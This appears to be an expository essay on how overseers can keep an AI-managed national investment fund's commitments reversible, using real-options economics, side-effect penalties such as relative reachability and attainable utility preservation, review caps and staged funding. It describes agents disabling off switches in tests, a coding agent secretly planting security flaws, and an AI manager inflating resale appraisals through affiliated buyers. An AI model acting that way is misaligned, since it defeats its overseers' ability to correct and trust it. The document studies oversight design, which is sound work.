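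A planner who replaced the two possible values with their average, 110, would miss this. Building now would seem to gain 18 and building next year only 10. Henry proved that planners who use averages this way choose the irreversible option too often, even if they have no dislike of risk.

The right to recover 90 makes it worth building a year earlier, so reversibility can be a reason to act sooner. The fund should pay no more than 3 for this right, because it could get 30 by waiting. Waiting would be better if the fund could recover less than 84. If it could recover the full 100, building now would beat waiting by 8 whatever the odds. This agrees with *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, which finds that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible investment.

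Few plants would resell for close to 84. At the 35 percent that Kermani and Ma found for the average industry, the right to sell would be worthless, because even the disappointing plant is worth more in use, at 60. For most physical plant, the fund will have to stay flexible by waiting or by investing in stages.

Some companies appear to invest in line with the theory. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with the decisions of Canadian copper mines and finds that it explains both the size and timing of their investments in capacity.

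### The overseers' separate option

An AI manager could do all this arithmetic correctly and still buy too little reversibility, because the arithmetic allows for uncertainty about the world but not for the overseers' uncertainty about the AI manager itself.

Suppose the AI manager has studied the plant and puts the chance of the bad outcome at 10 percent. The builder offers a general-purpose version for an extra 4. If things went badly, the fund could sell that version for 90, compared with 60 for the specialized one. By the AI manager's forecast, paying the extra 4 gives the fund a 10 percent chance of saving 30, which is worth only 3, so it chooses the specialized plant.

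The overseers think there is a one in ten chance that the AI manager's forecasts are biased, and that if they are, the true chance of a bad outcome is 70 percent.

| | AI manager | Overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bad outcome | 10% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% |
| Value of being able to sell for 90 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Extra cost | 4 | 4 |
| Better version | Specialized | General-purpose |

An AI manager that allowed for its own mistakes would come closer to the overseers' answer, but it can't fully allow for a bias it hasn't detected. Better forecasting also won't help if its aims are wrong. For example, a manager that aimed to grow the industry for its own sake would count an unwanted plant as a success and place no value on being able to sell it.

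A biased manager also repeats the same mistake. If the fund builds 20 of these plants, about two will disappoint with sound forecasts and about 14 with biased ones. With 14 plants for sale at once, each might fetch 70 instead of 90. The general-purpose version would then be worth only 3.4 to the overseers, less than its extra cost. Resale value is least dependable when the manager has been wrong about many plants at once, so the overseers should pay more for the right to sell at a price an outside buyer has already agreed to.

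If the price of 90 is secure, the overseers could correct the AI manager's choice with a charge. They put the chance of a bad outcome 6 percentage points higher than the manager does, so they would charge it 0.06 for every unit of value that a design would lose on bad news and a more flexible one would save. The charge on the specialized plant is 0.06 × 30, or 1.8. Adding this to the manager's own figure of 3 gives 4.8, which leads the manager to pick the general-purpose version.

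### Relative reachability

AI researchers have designed penalties that make an agent count the options it destroys. An early one is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

reward − β × d

where d is the average loss of access to possible future states and β sets how much that loss matters:

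d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline for comparison, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R measures how easily the agent can get to a state. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and between 0 and 1 if getting there takes time.

Suppose there are four possible states, and in the baseline the agent could reach each almost at once. An action leaves access to two states unchanged, halves access to the third and makes the fourth unreachable. Then d is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or 0.375.

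Weighting the penalty by β allows the agent to cause damage when the benefit is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to walk around a vase instead of breaking it to save a moment, but also to break eggs when someone asks for an omelette, which a ban on all irreversible actions would prevent.

If the agent's baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by others. In one test, set in a small grid world with a sushi conveyor belt, the agent took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it. An AI manager with this baseline might prop up every private firm that was about to close.

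Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on to be smashed, because the baseline world contained a broken vase. The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three main tests.

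### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from a problem close to the fund's. If a factory robot with a badly specified goal breaks expensive equipment, its designers can fix the goal but not the equipment. Once an agent has made the right goal unattainable, they write, "correction is futile". Their agent receives

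R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task. Each Q<sub>i</sub> is how well the agent could do at some other goal i after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of two other goals after doing nothing, but 7 on one and 11 on the other after an action. The changes of 3 and 1 add up to 4 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.2 × λ.

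Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly specified the task reward might be. The overseers' charge of 0.06 similarly reflects their doubts about the AI manager.

The other goals can be random. The designers don't know the right goal, but breaking a machine makes so many goals harder to achieve that a random sample will probably include some of them. Five random goals were enough in one of the tests.

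The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. The full method got the best result in all five small grid worlds tested, and it left the off switch alone. A version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, and so did a version that could not look several steps ahead.

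The method also works in a richer setting, though less reliably. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a game in which patterns of cells grow and die, and didn't tell the agent to protect the green patterns. In three tasks with static surroundings, the penalized agent did 28, 63 and about 75 percent as much damage to them as an ordinary agent. In a task with changing surroundings, which is more like an economy, it did 39 percent as much damage and earned slightly more reward. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting layout often protected the patterns better in the static tasks, but in the changing one it left the agent wandering about and usually earning nothing.

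Both papers also show that λ can be too high. In the grid worlds, the agent never finished its task once λ exceeded 1, because finishing ended the game and made every other goal unreachable. In the cell game, the agent eventually stopped moving.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty automatically, raising λ after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. They tested this on a coding agent with secret instructions to plant security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. Flawed code got through in 5 percent of cases, which matched the target, compared with 55 percent without the method. But the share of problems solved fell from 29 to 14 percent. Overman and Bayati note that the method needs a baseline action known to be safe and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If an AI manager builds one large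 dam a decade, its overseers will have very few outcomes from which to set λ.

### Putting caution above the task

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both let a large enough reward outweigh lost options. Nayebi's framework, first posted in 2025, doesn't. It adds up the AI's five scores, of which caution ranks fourth and the task last, using weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub>. The caution score is a form of attainable utility preservation for an AI that cannot observe everything. Its weight has to satisfy

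α<sub>4</sub> > (2B / |c|) × α<sub>5</sub>

where the task score lies between −B and B, and c is the mildest caution penalty that counts. If B is 10 and |c| is 0.1, caution needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. Even the mildest penalty then costs the AI more than 20 points of task score, which is the whole distance between the worst and best possible results.

In the basic model, the AI can act on its own, shut down, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it. Nayebi proves that the best policy under these weights is always to propose and wait, tell the truth, and leave the off switch working. In a version with many rounds, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the AI has learned the scores and how well it plans.

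The longer version also includes a measure of lost control, L, which runs from 0 to 1. Risky or irreversible actions raise L quickly, and designers can make a late shutdown worth only (1 − L) times an early one. If an immediate shutdown is worth 10 and L has reached 0.4, shutting down is worth only 6. This is a simple way to represent how delay reduces the value of an override, but L is included for the proof, and the AI gets no reward for keeping it low.

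The caution score's effect on the fund depends a lot on which goals it covers. Nayebi's examples include whether people can still switch the system off and whether its values are unchanged. A chemical plant affects neither, so the AI manager could build a hundred of them without a penalty. If the goals also included everything the country might want to build instead, almost any plant would trigger a penalty that no return could outweigh. Nayebi leaves the choice of goals to designers and describes learning accurate scores as the main remaining challenge.

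### Penalties for an agent whose job is to change the economy

An AI fund manager is supposed to move capital, and each investment rules out others, whereas a cleaning robot can do its job and leave nearly everything else alone. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every change, instead of only losses, can hinder desirable change. Such a penalty might still work for a fund if the overseers had the manager weigh it against expected returns and changed some of its design.

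At a rate of 0.06, the penalty would not stop useful investment. A specialized plant that costs 100 and would be worth 60 after bad news leaves 40 unrecovered. Even if the overseers applied the penalty to all 40, it would come to 2.4, while the AI manager forecasts an average gain of 58 from the plant. The penalty would change the AI manager's decision only when the choice was close. Absolute priority makes sense for a short list of things that no return would justify, such as changes to who can overrule the AI manager.

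Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an owner of 60 percent of the economy. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. An agent that compares its actions with doing nothing therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. If the AI manager did nothing, machines would wear out and suppliers would close, and many harmful investments would look harmless by comparison. A better baseline would be a standing plan that replaces worn-out equipment and keeps the rest of the money in bonds.

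The penalty should also measure the overseers' options instead of the AI manager's. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still achieve. An AI manager that built a network only its own software could run might keep nearly all of its options while the overseers lost most of theirs. The calculation should therefore assume that human staff have taken over, which brings it closer to non-obstruction, Turner's test of what people can attain.

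Nobody could list every possible state of an economy. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is already impractical beyond small grid worlds, and suggest using a representative set of states instead. The overseers could choose ten alternative plans for the country and estimate how much of each they could still carry out, or charge for the money the fund could not recover. Outside appraisers should make the estimates, because the AI manager could make a plant look easy to sell by having another of the fund's companies offer to buy it.

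Requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse would be simpler than a penalty. Waghmare and Sufi built such a gate for software agents and replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded sessions through it. It would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times a session. Approval at that rate is manageable for large projects, but it would be much harder for a manager making thousands of small commitments. A penalty could work there without anyone reviewing each commitment.

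Neither a charge nor an approval rule gives the AI manager better investments to choose from. Zhai and colleagues point out that the only way to make an agent's actions easier to undo is to change its tools or the order of its work, for example by adding ways to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last. If every contract on offer lacks an exit, a charge can only make the manager sign fewer of them.

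### When waiting is irreversible

Waiting seems cautious in the plant example because the fund can still build a year later. Suppose instead that the only capable builder might close before then. If the chance of that is 40 percent, waiting is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, the same as building immediately with no way to reverse the decision. If the chance is higher, the fund should build now.

Climate policy has the same difficulty. A country that delays cutting emissions adds carbon dioxide that it cannot easily remove from the atmosphere, while one that acts early may sink money into equipment that proves unnecessary. Kolstad (1996) analyses the tension between these two risks in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Alistair and David Ulph state their conclusion in the title of their 1994 paper, *Global Warming: Why Irreversibility May Not Require Lower Current Emissions of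 Greenhouse Gases*. An AI manager deciding whether to replace coal plants would face both risks, and a penalty that counted only sunk money would push it towards delay.

Expecting better information later does not always justify committing less now, even when waiting does no damage. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared people who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. In one model, a planner who can pave farmland but never restore it paves less when expecting better information. In another, a firm buys machines first and hires workers later, and expecting better information can lead it to buy more or fewer machines.

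Suppose a machine costs 10 and cannot be resold, a crew costs 20, and the output will sell for either 48 or 10, with equal chances. If the firm must hire the crew before it learns the price, it expects to earn 29 − 20 = 9 before paying for the machine, so it doesn't buy one. If it can learn the price first, it will hire only when the price is 48, earning 28 half the time, or 14 on average, so it buys the machine. Better information leads the firm to make an irreversible investment it would otherwise have avoided, because it needs the machine to take advantage of a high price.

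This depends on the firm having to buy the machine in advance. If it could buy after learning the price, it would make 18 half the time, or 9 on average, compared with 4 from buying early, so waiting would again be better. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, make the general point that the usual preference for flexibility returns if firms can adjust their capital later. They also argue that the real exceptions are rather special and probably not important in practice, though Fisher, who wrote the 1974 paper with Arrow, was partly defending his own result. One exception, identified in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, is that the preference can fail for people who are very reluctant to shift consumption from one year to another.

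A fund that builds power lines and ports may face the machine-buying case fairly often, because these take years to build and other industries need them to respond to good news. A charge on sunk money alone would discourage the AI manager from building such spare capacity, even where it would give the overseers more choices later. The overseers should therefore credit an investment for the options it opens as well as charge it for those it closes.

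## Commitments made in stages or with a way out

A charge for irreversibility makes the AI manager favour the more flexible of its existing options. The overseers can also create more flexible options by having the fund commit money in stages and agree exit terms before it signs.

### Committing less at a time

A staged commitment releases money in steps, and each step needs a new decision. Suppose a plant costs 35 and has a 60 percent chance of working. It will be worth 60 if it works and 10 if it fails. Building it in one go gains 5 on average. If the fund can instead spend the first 5 on a pilot line that shows whether the process works, it gains 25 in the good case and loses 5 in the bad one, or gains 13 on average. The extra 8 comes from not spending another 30 on a plant worth 10 when the pilot fails.

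Staging reduces sunk cost only if the fund learns something from the cheap early steps. If a fund pours all the concrete before testing the process, it has split up its payments, but the test comes too late to help it decide whether to build.

Some things, such as whether anybody wants a plant's output, become clear only once the plant is running. With one large plant, the fund learns this after spending the whole 35. It could instead plan five small units, build and run two, and then decide about the rest. Suppose the small units cost 20 percent more in total, or 8.4 each. If demand is weak and the fund sells the equipment at the average recovery rate of 35 percent, it loses 10.9 on two small units, compared with 22.8 on the large plant. If demand is good, building all five small units costs an extra 7. The small units are therefore worthwhile only if the chance of weak demand is above about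 37 percent. With a cost penalty of 5 percent, that threshold falls to about 12 percent. Each unit must also be able to work without the others, unlike the stadium inside the Line, which depended on the structure around it.

Shares can already be bought in small amounts, and buying them slowly keeps the exit cheap. In the earlier example, the fund loses about 4 if it swaps 40 of an industry worth 200 for other shares. After one year of slow buying it would hold only 13.3, and swapping those would lose about 0.4. A third of the shares costs about a ninth as much to sell, because the fund sells fewer of them and pushes the price down less on each. If an AI manager bought all 40 in the first month, its overseers would have no chance to sell at the lower cost.

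Keeping a rival technology in use guards against lock-in. In Arthur's model, people who prefer technology B keep choosing it until A is more than 20 adopters ahead. A fund that equips 100 factories could stay below that threshold by putting 58 on A and 42 on B. But A would then improve less than if all 100 used it, and the fund would pay for two kinds of training and spare parts. Keeping only two or three plants on B would be cheaper and would preserve a group of engineers who know how to build it, but it would not stop A from dominating the market.

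### Agreeing the exit beforehand

A waiting period lets overseers undo mistakes that somebody would notice quickly. The AI manager signs a contract that binds the fund only after, say, 60 days, and until then the overseers can cancel without paying. The supplier knows this and holds off its spending, so cancelling does little harm. A waiting period is most useful when the AI manager signs contracts faster than people can read them. The period should start when the overseers receive the documents, because otherwise the AI manager could use up most of it before they see anything. A seller who holds a price open for two months will probably want something in return, and a rival buyer may take the asset in the meantime.

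Leasing moves the risk of a poor resale to the leasing company. Judging by the aerospace auctions, a leasing company that lets the fund return a forklift at any time risks about 41 percent of the machine's cost, and it can rent the forklift to another builder. With a profiler, the machine that cuts long sections of wing, it would risk 83 percent, so it would probably insist on a lease long enough to recover the whole price. That would leave the fund about as committed as if it had bought the machine. If the fund owns 60 percent of the leasing company, it still bears 60 percent of any loss.

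A break clause lets one side end a contract early at a price that both sides have already agreed. Without one, the overseers have to guess what a court will award, and German utilities and American savings banks waited years to find out. The supplier in the earlier example will spend 13 altogether and expects a profit of 2. A fair exit price covers that profit and whatever spending the supplier can't recover by selling its equipment:

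| When the fund cancels | Spent so far | Salvage | Exit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Partway | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Shortly before delivery | 10 | 3 | 9 |

The contract can set these prices by date instead of by the supplier's receipts. A supplier that spends faster than the timetable then does so at its own risk, which gives it a reason to slow down when it suspects that the fund will cancel. The overseers also know the cost of leaving when they consider an override, without having to wait for a judgment.

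### How venture investors stage their money

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, many of which fail, and they usually pay in rounds. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on a company more often if its industry had fewer tangible assets, spent more on research, or had a high market value compared with its book value, which usually means the value lies in future growth. They kept the right to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public.

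This pattern fits the argument about reversal cost. Investors can sell a failed company's warehouse, but they may have nothing to sell if the company spent everything on researchers' wages. That gives them more reason to check on such a company early.

Distance has a similar effect. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors who are farther from a company use more financing rounds, leave less time between them and put less money into each. An investor who can't easily visit presumably relies more on the threat of withholding the next payment. Overseers who can't follow an AI manager's reasoning are in much the same position.

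These studies describe what investors choose to do, and investors with their own money at stake probably have good reasons for their choices. But a venture investor usually judges one company in a familiar business, while the fund's overseers would have to judge most of an economy. Stopping is also easier for a young company, which can quit hiring within a week, than for a dam project that is half built.

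### The Thames plan

London's flood planners also make decisions in stages, though a flood barrier is much harder to divide. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that close across the river when a high tide threatens the city. Replacing it means committing to one design for many decades without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, and its partners published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the plan as an early use of adaptive pathways, in which planners prepare several sequences of works and decide in advance how to choose between them as evidence arrives. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a general version in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. For each measure, planners work out the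 conditions in which it would stop being good enough. They then choose signs to watch for and set triggers early enough to leave time to put the next measure in place.

According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check indicators such as sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk every five years, and update the whole plan every ten years. In the meantime, they do smaller works that keep later choices open. For instance, developers can build river walls that can be raised later. Higher walls upstream would let more tides through, so the barrier would close less often and staff could maintain it properly.

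The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that, in the first full review, the agency brought the deadline for the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Two options had looked best in 2012, but the review found the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together. The agency therefore kept every option open and will reassess them by 2030. If it had committed to one of the two favourites in 2012, it would have acted on a ranking that its later analysis no longer clearly supports.

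The Environment Agency added a summary of the latest check, the 15-year monitoring review, to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) web page on 6 August 2026. Later that month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, not in 2070, because its gates close more often than planners expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, that cost is more than double earlier public estimates, and the decision may be needed almost at once.

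The latest safe date for a decision is the date London needs the new barrier minus the time it takes to build. The plan's deadline is 2040, which allows 30 years of work on a barrier due in 2070. If London needs the barrier by 2060, the deadline becomes 2030, and if it needs it by 2050, the deadline was 2020.

So a decision date set in advance can be wrong for the same reason as any other forecast, and it does most harm when people treat it as permission to wait. The regular reviews partly correct for this, since the 2023 update had already brought the decision forward by ten years. The smaller works may also fail. Rosanes mentions that some people in the agency have doubts about the upstream defences because so many landowners would have to cooperate. Overseers who let the AI manager delay a large project would need to recalculate the deadline whenever there was a change in how long the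 project would take to build or when it would be needed. They would also need to check that the measures meant to allow the delay were going ahead.

### The Bank of England's temporary bonds

In September 2022 a British budget announcement set off a steep fall in the price of gilts (UK government bonds). Funds that managed pension money had borrowed to buy gilts, and as prices fell they had to sell, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England announced that it would buy gilts until 14 October and sell them once the market had calmed.

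The Bank of England (2023) reported on 12 January that it had sold the whole £19.3 billion portfolio. The sales raised £23.1 billion, according to the Bank's *Asset Purchase Facility Quarterly Report*, so the recoverable share was about 1.2. A profitable exit within 16 weeks is unusual, and several features of the programme made it easier.

*Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) begins with the fixed end date. On 11 October the Bank's governor repeated that the Bank would not extend it, and the pension funds then sold faster. The believable deadline gave them a reason to repair their finances instead of relying on the Bank.

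The Bank also kept the purchase small. It bought only the kinds of gilt that funds were selling under pressure, and only at prices low enough to put off sellers who had a choice. It initially offered to buy up to £65 billion over the 13 days but bought less than a third of that.

When the Bank sold the gilts, it let buyers set the pace. Dealers could bid for any of them in half-hour windows three times a week. The Bank accepted only prices above the middle of the market's range, but big buyers still found these attractive because dealers normally charge more to supply large amounts. It usually refused to sell a gilt if its price had dropped sharply since the day before. The Bank said publicly that it would be content to sell little or nothing if demand was weak, so investors had no reason to fear heavy sales. Alexander and colleagues write that the Bank considered limiting each day's sales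 but decided against it, partly because the portfolio was relatively small.

They were assessing their own employer's work, but the dates and amounts are public. The profit owed more to luck than to design, because gilt prices recovered soon after the purchases ended. If prices had kept falling, the same selling rules would have left the Bank holding its gilts for much longer, and it had never promised to finish selling by a set date.

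The Bank of Japan bought exchange-traded funds for over a decade without a fixed end date. Selling them would have taken more than a century at the pace it first chose in 2025, and will still take about 43 years at the faster pace it announced in October 2026. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the Bank of Japan's holding is far larger and because a gilt, unlike a share, eventually repays its owner even if nobody wants to buy it. For the imagined fund, an announced end date would be most useful for purchase guarantees. Suppliers who know that the fund will buy for only three years won't build for permanent demand, so fewer of them will be stranded when it stops. But fewer will build at all, which matters if the industry turns out to be a good idea.

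### A cap on what can be lost between reviews

Overseers still have to decide how much flexibility is enough. One simple rule is to cap the unrecoverable part of new commitments between one review and the next:

Σ (1 − r) × K ≤ cap

The sum covers every commitment since the last review. For each one, K is its size and r is the share the fund could recover if the overseers stopped everything at the next review. Suppose the cap is 10, or 1 percent of the fund. The AI manager could then put 10 into a dam with no resale value, about 15 into average industrial plant, or far more into government bonds. It can choose freely among these as long as the sum stays within the cap.

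The model of delay shows how the cap and the review dates work together. If the fund commits m a year and the overseers review it after T years, the unrecoverable part is

m × [T − 3 × (1 − e<sup>−0.3T</sup>)]

After one year, the part in square brackets is 0.222. At 30 a year, the loss is 30 × 0.222, or about 6.7, which is within the cap of 10. After three years, the part in brackets is 1.22 and the loss is 30 × 1.22, or 36.6, which is over the cap. To stay within the cap for three years, the fund could commit only 10 / 1.22, or about 8.2 a year.

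| Time between reviews | Loss for each 1 a year | Most it can commit per year | Most it can commit before the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.082 | 122 | 61 |
| 1 year | 0.222 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 years | 0.646 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 3 years | 1.220 | 8.2 | 25 |

The AI manager plans to invest only 30 a year, so yearly reviews would not slow it down. Its planned investment would still fit under the cap with reviews 15 months apart, but with reviews three years apart it would have to give up nearly three quarters of its programme. Frequent reviews therefore give the AI manager more freedom, so investment staff and ministers should be more willing to accept them.

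The model treats all money alike, so it is worth repeating the sum for one year of the AI manager's actual mix. The table uses the average recovery rate for plant and assumes that suppliers have already done most of their spending:

| | Committed in a year | Share lost on leaving | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 13.3 | 3% | 0.4 |
| New plant | 11.7 | 65% | 7.6 |
| Purchase guarantees | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
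| Total | 30 | | 11.0 |

This is slightly over the cap. The AI manager could comply by holding back about 2 of the plant until after the review, or by using leases and smaller units to raise the plant's recoverable share. Outside appraisers should estimate r, because the AI manager could build 25 instead of 15 if it persuaded everyone that average plant would recover 60 percent instead of 35.

Staging can't bring every project under the cap. A dam that costs 40 and has no resale value breaks a cap of 10 however the fund schedules the payments. The overseers shouldn't approve the first 5 for foundations as a staged commitment, because once the foundations exist, finishing the dam is often cheaper than stopping, and the fund is nearly committed to the full 40. They should count the whole 40 on the first day and approve it, if at all, as an exception. They can still stage the surveys, design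 and permits, which cost much less and can reveal serious problems before construction starts.

### Reviews that catch something

A yearly review keeps the loss to 6.7 only if the overseers recognize the mistake. Suppose each review has some chance of catching it, and everybody notices by the end of year three anyway:

| Chance that a review catches the mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 |
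| 50% | 17.3 |
| 10% | 32.1 |
| 0% | 36.6 |

Overseers who catch one mistake in ten have most of the trouble of holding reviews and very little of the benefit.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They advise developers of software agents to work out before deployment whether each type of action can be reversed, compensated for or paused. If repair is impossible, they say, developers should admit it and check more carefully before the agent acts. Shi and DiFranzo think actions that are harder to repair need more evidence and independent review.

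Current practice seems to fall short of this. Shi and DiFranzo looked at 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found a clear description of the agent's tools in 40, a clear check before consequential actions in 6, an independent checker in 4, and a way to recover from errors in 2. One person did most of the classifying, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so the counts are better evidence about the documents than about the systems.

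Following this advice, the overseers would let the AI manager trade government bonds without asking, and save their attention for plants and long contracts. They should also insist on evidence that doesn't pass through the AI manager, such as orders from customers the fund doesn't control and firm offers from outside buyers for a plant. Shi and DiFranzo note that a checker with the same model and information as the agent can share the agent's blind spots.

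The overseers could also write down at the start what would make them stop, before anyone has a decision to defend. Funding should end unless they vote to renew it, so that it doesn't continue just because they have lost interest. Even with both measures, deciding whether to stop will still be hard.

### When funders keep paying

Overseers may sensibly keep funding a project they know is bad. Suppose a project has cost 10 so far, needs another 10, and will then be worth 14, while stopping now would recover 2. Finishing loses 6 overall and stopping loses 8, so the overseers have reason to finish a project that nobody would have started knowing these figures.

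Once the first loan has been spent, a lender with plenty of money does best to refinance the project, so it can't make a believable threat to stop. Builders can work this out in advance, and if they earn fees whether or not a project succeeds, they will propose bad projects and rely on a second payment. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modelled this in 1995 in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*.

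In the model in *Preferred Stock in Venture Capital Financing* (Ippolito, 2007), venture investors who discover poor performance want to punish it by closing the company. If the company's assets are specialized and would sell at a loss, the investors renegotiate instead, so the threat of closure loses its force. Projects with such assets most need staged funding, but they are also the hardest for funders to stop.

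A strict rule against second payments would cost the fund an extra 2 on each bad project already under way, but would save 6 on each one that builders no longer propose. The rule saves money overall if it deters more than a quarter of bad projects. It is hard to keep because the fund knows it will lose the 2 but can only guess how many projects the rule deters.

Dewatripont and Maskin's answer is to divide the funding among lenders who are too small to refinance a project alone. The fund could do something similar by giving the money for later stages to a separate body with its own budget and staff, who would have no earlier decision to defend. But in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, lenders who can't refinance also turn away good projects that are slow to pay, which matters for a long-term investor. Ippolito finds that preferred stock, a type of share, reduces the refinancing problem for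 venture investors by giving them first claim on whatever a closed company's assets fetch. It would help the fund less, because first claim doesn't make a specialized machine more valuable, and the fund probably owns many of the other creditors.

### Reversible steps that add up

A cap on new commitments also does not cover the growing losses from old ones. If the overseers review the industry every year and approve it each time, new commitments put 6.7 at risk annually, which is below the cap of 10. But the earlier commitments keep getting harder to undo, so the total loss from leaving rises by 12.7 in the second year and by 17.2 in the third. The total is then 36.6, the same as it would have been without any reviews.

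Commitments can also make each other harder to undo. If enough companies switch to a new technology together, going back becomes expensive for everyone, and plants that would resell well one at a time fetch less when many are for sale at once. An AI manager could reach a position that nobody can leave, whether or not it intended to, even if every step it proposed looked reversible.

The overseers therefore need a second limit, on the total. At each review, appraisers would estimate what the fund would lose if it had to sell all its holdings in the industry in the same period. With a limit of 20, the AI manager in the example would have to stop shortly after the end of the second year, when the total is 19.4. The overseers could then raise the limit, but they would have to vote to do so, knowing how much harder it had become to leave the industry.

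This limit makes more sense for each industry or strategy than for the whole fund. An economy needs power stations and railways, but most of the money spent on them can't be recovered, so a fund that kept nearly all its capital recoverable would hardly build anything.

### What partners charge for an exit

Partners who accept the risk of an early exit will charge for it. The amount depends on what the fund pays when it leaves and on whether the two sides agree about how likely an early exit is.

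Suppose the fund thinks there is a 10 percent chance it will cancel the purchase guarantee after the supplier has spent 10, but the supplier fears the chance is 40 percent. The supplier still wants an average profit of 2.

| Payment if the fund cancels | Price the supplier asks | What the fund expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 15 | 14.4 |

With an exit payment of 9, the supplier makes a profit of 2 whether or not the fund cancels, so its fears about cancellation don't affect the price. With a payment of 5, the fund saves 4 if it cancels, which is unlikely, but pays an extra 2.7 whenever it doesn't. A low exit payment is therefore most expensive for a fund with a bad reputation, including one whose previous overseers broke their promises.

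Even full compensation for the supplier doesn't cover everyone a project needs. A shipping line may move its business to a new port only if it expects the port to be open for 30 years, and the fund can't agree a break clause with every firm that would follow it there. In such cases the overseers may have to make a binding commitment and count the full amount against the cap on the day they sign.
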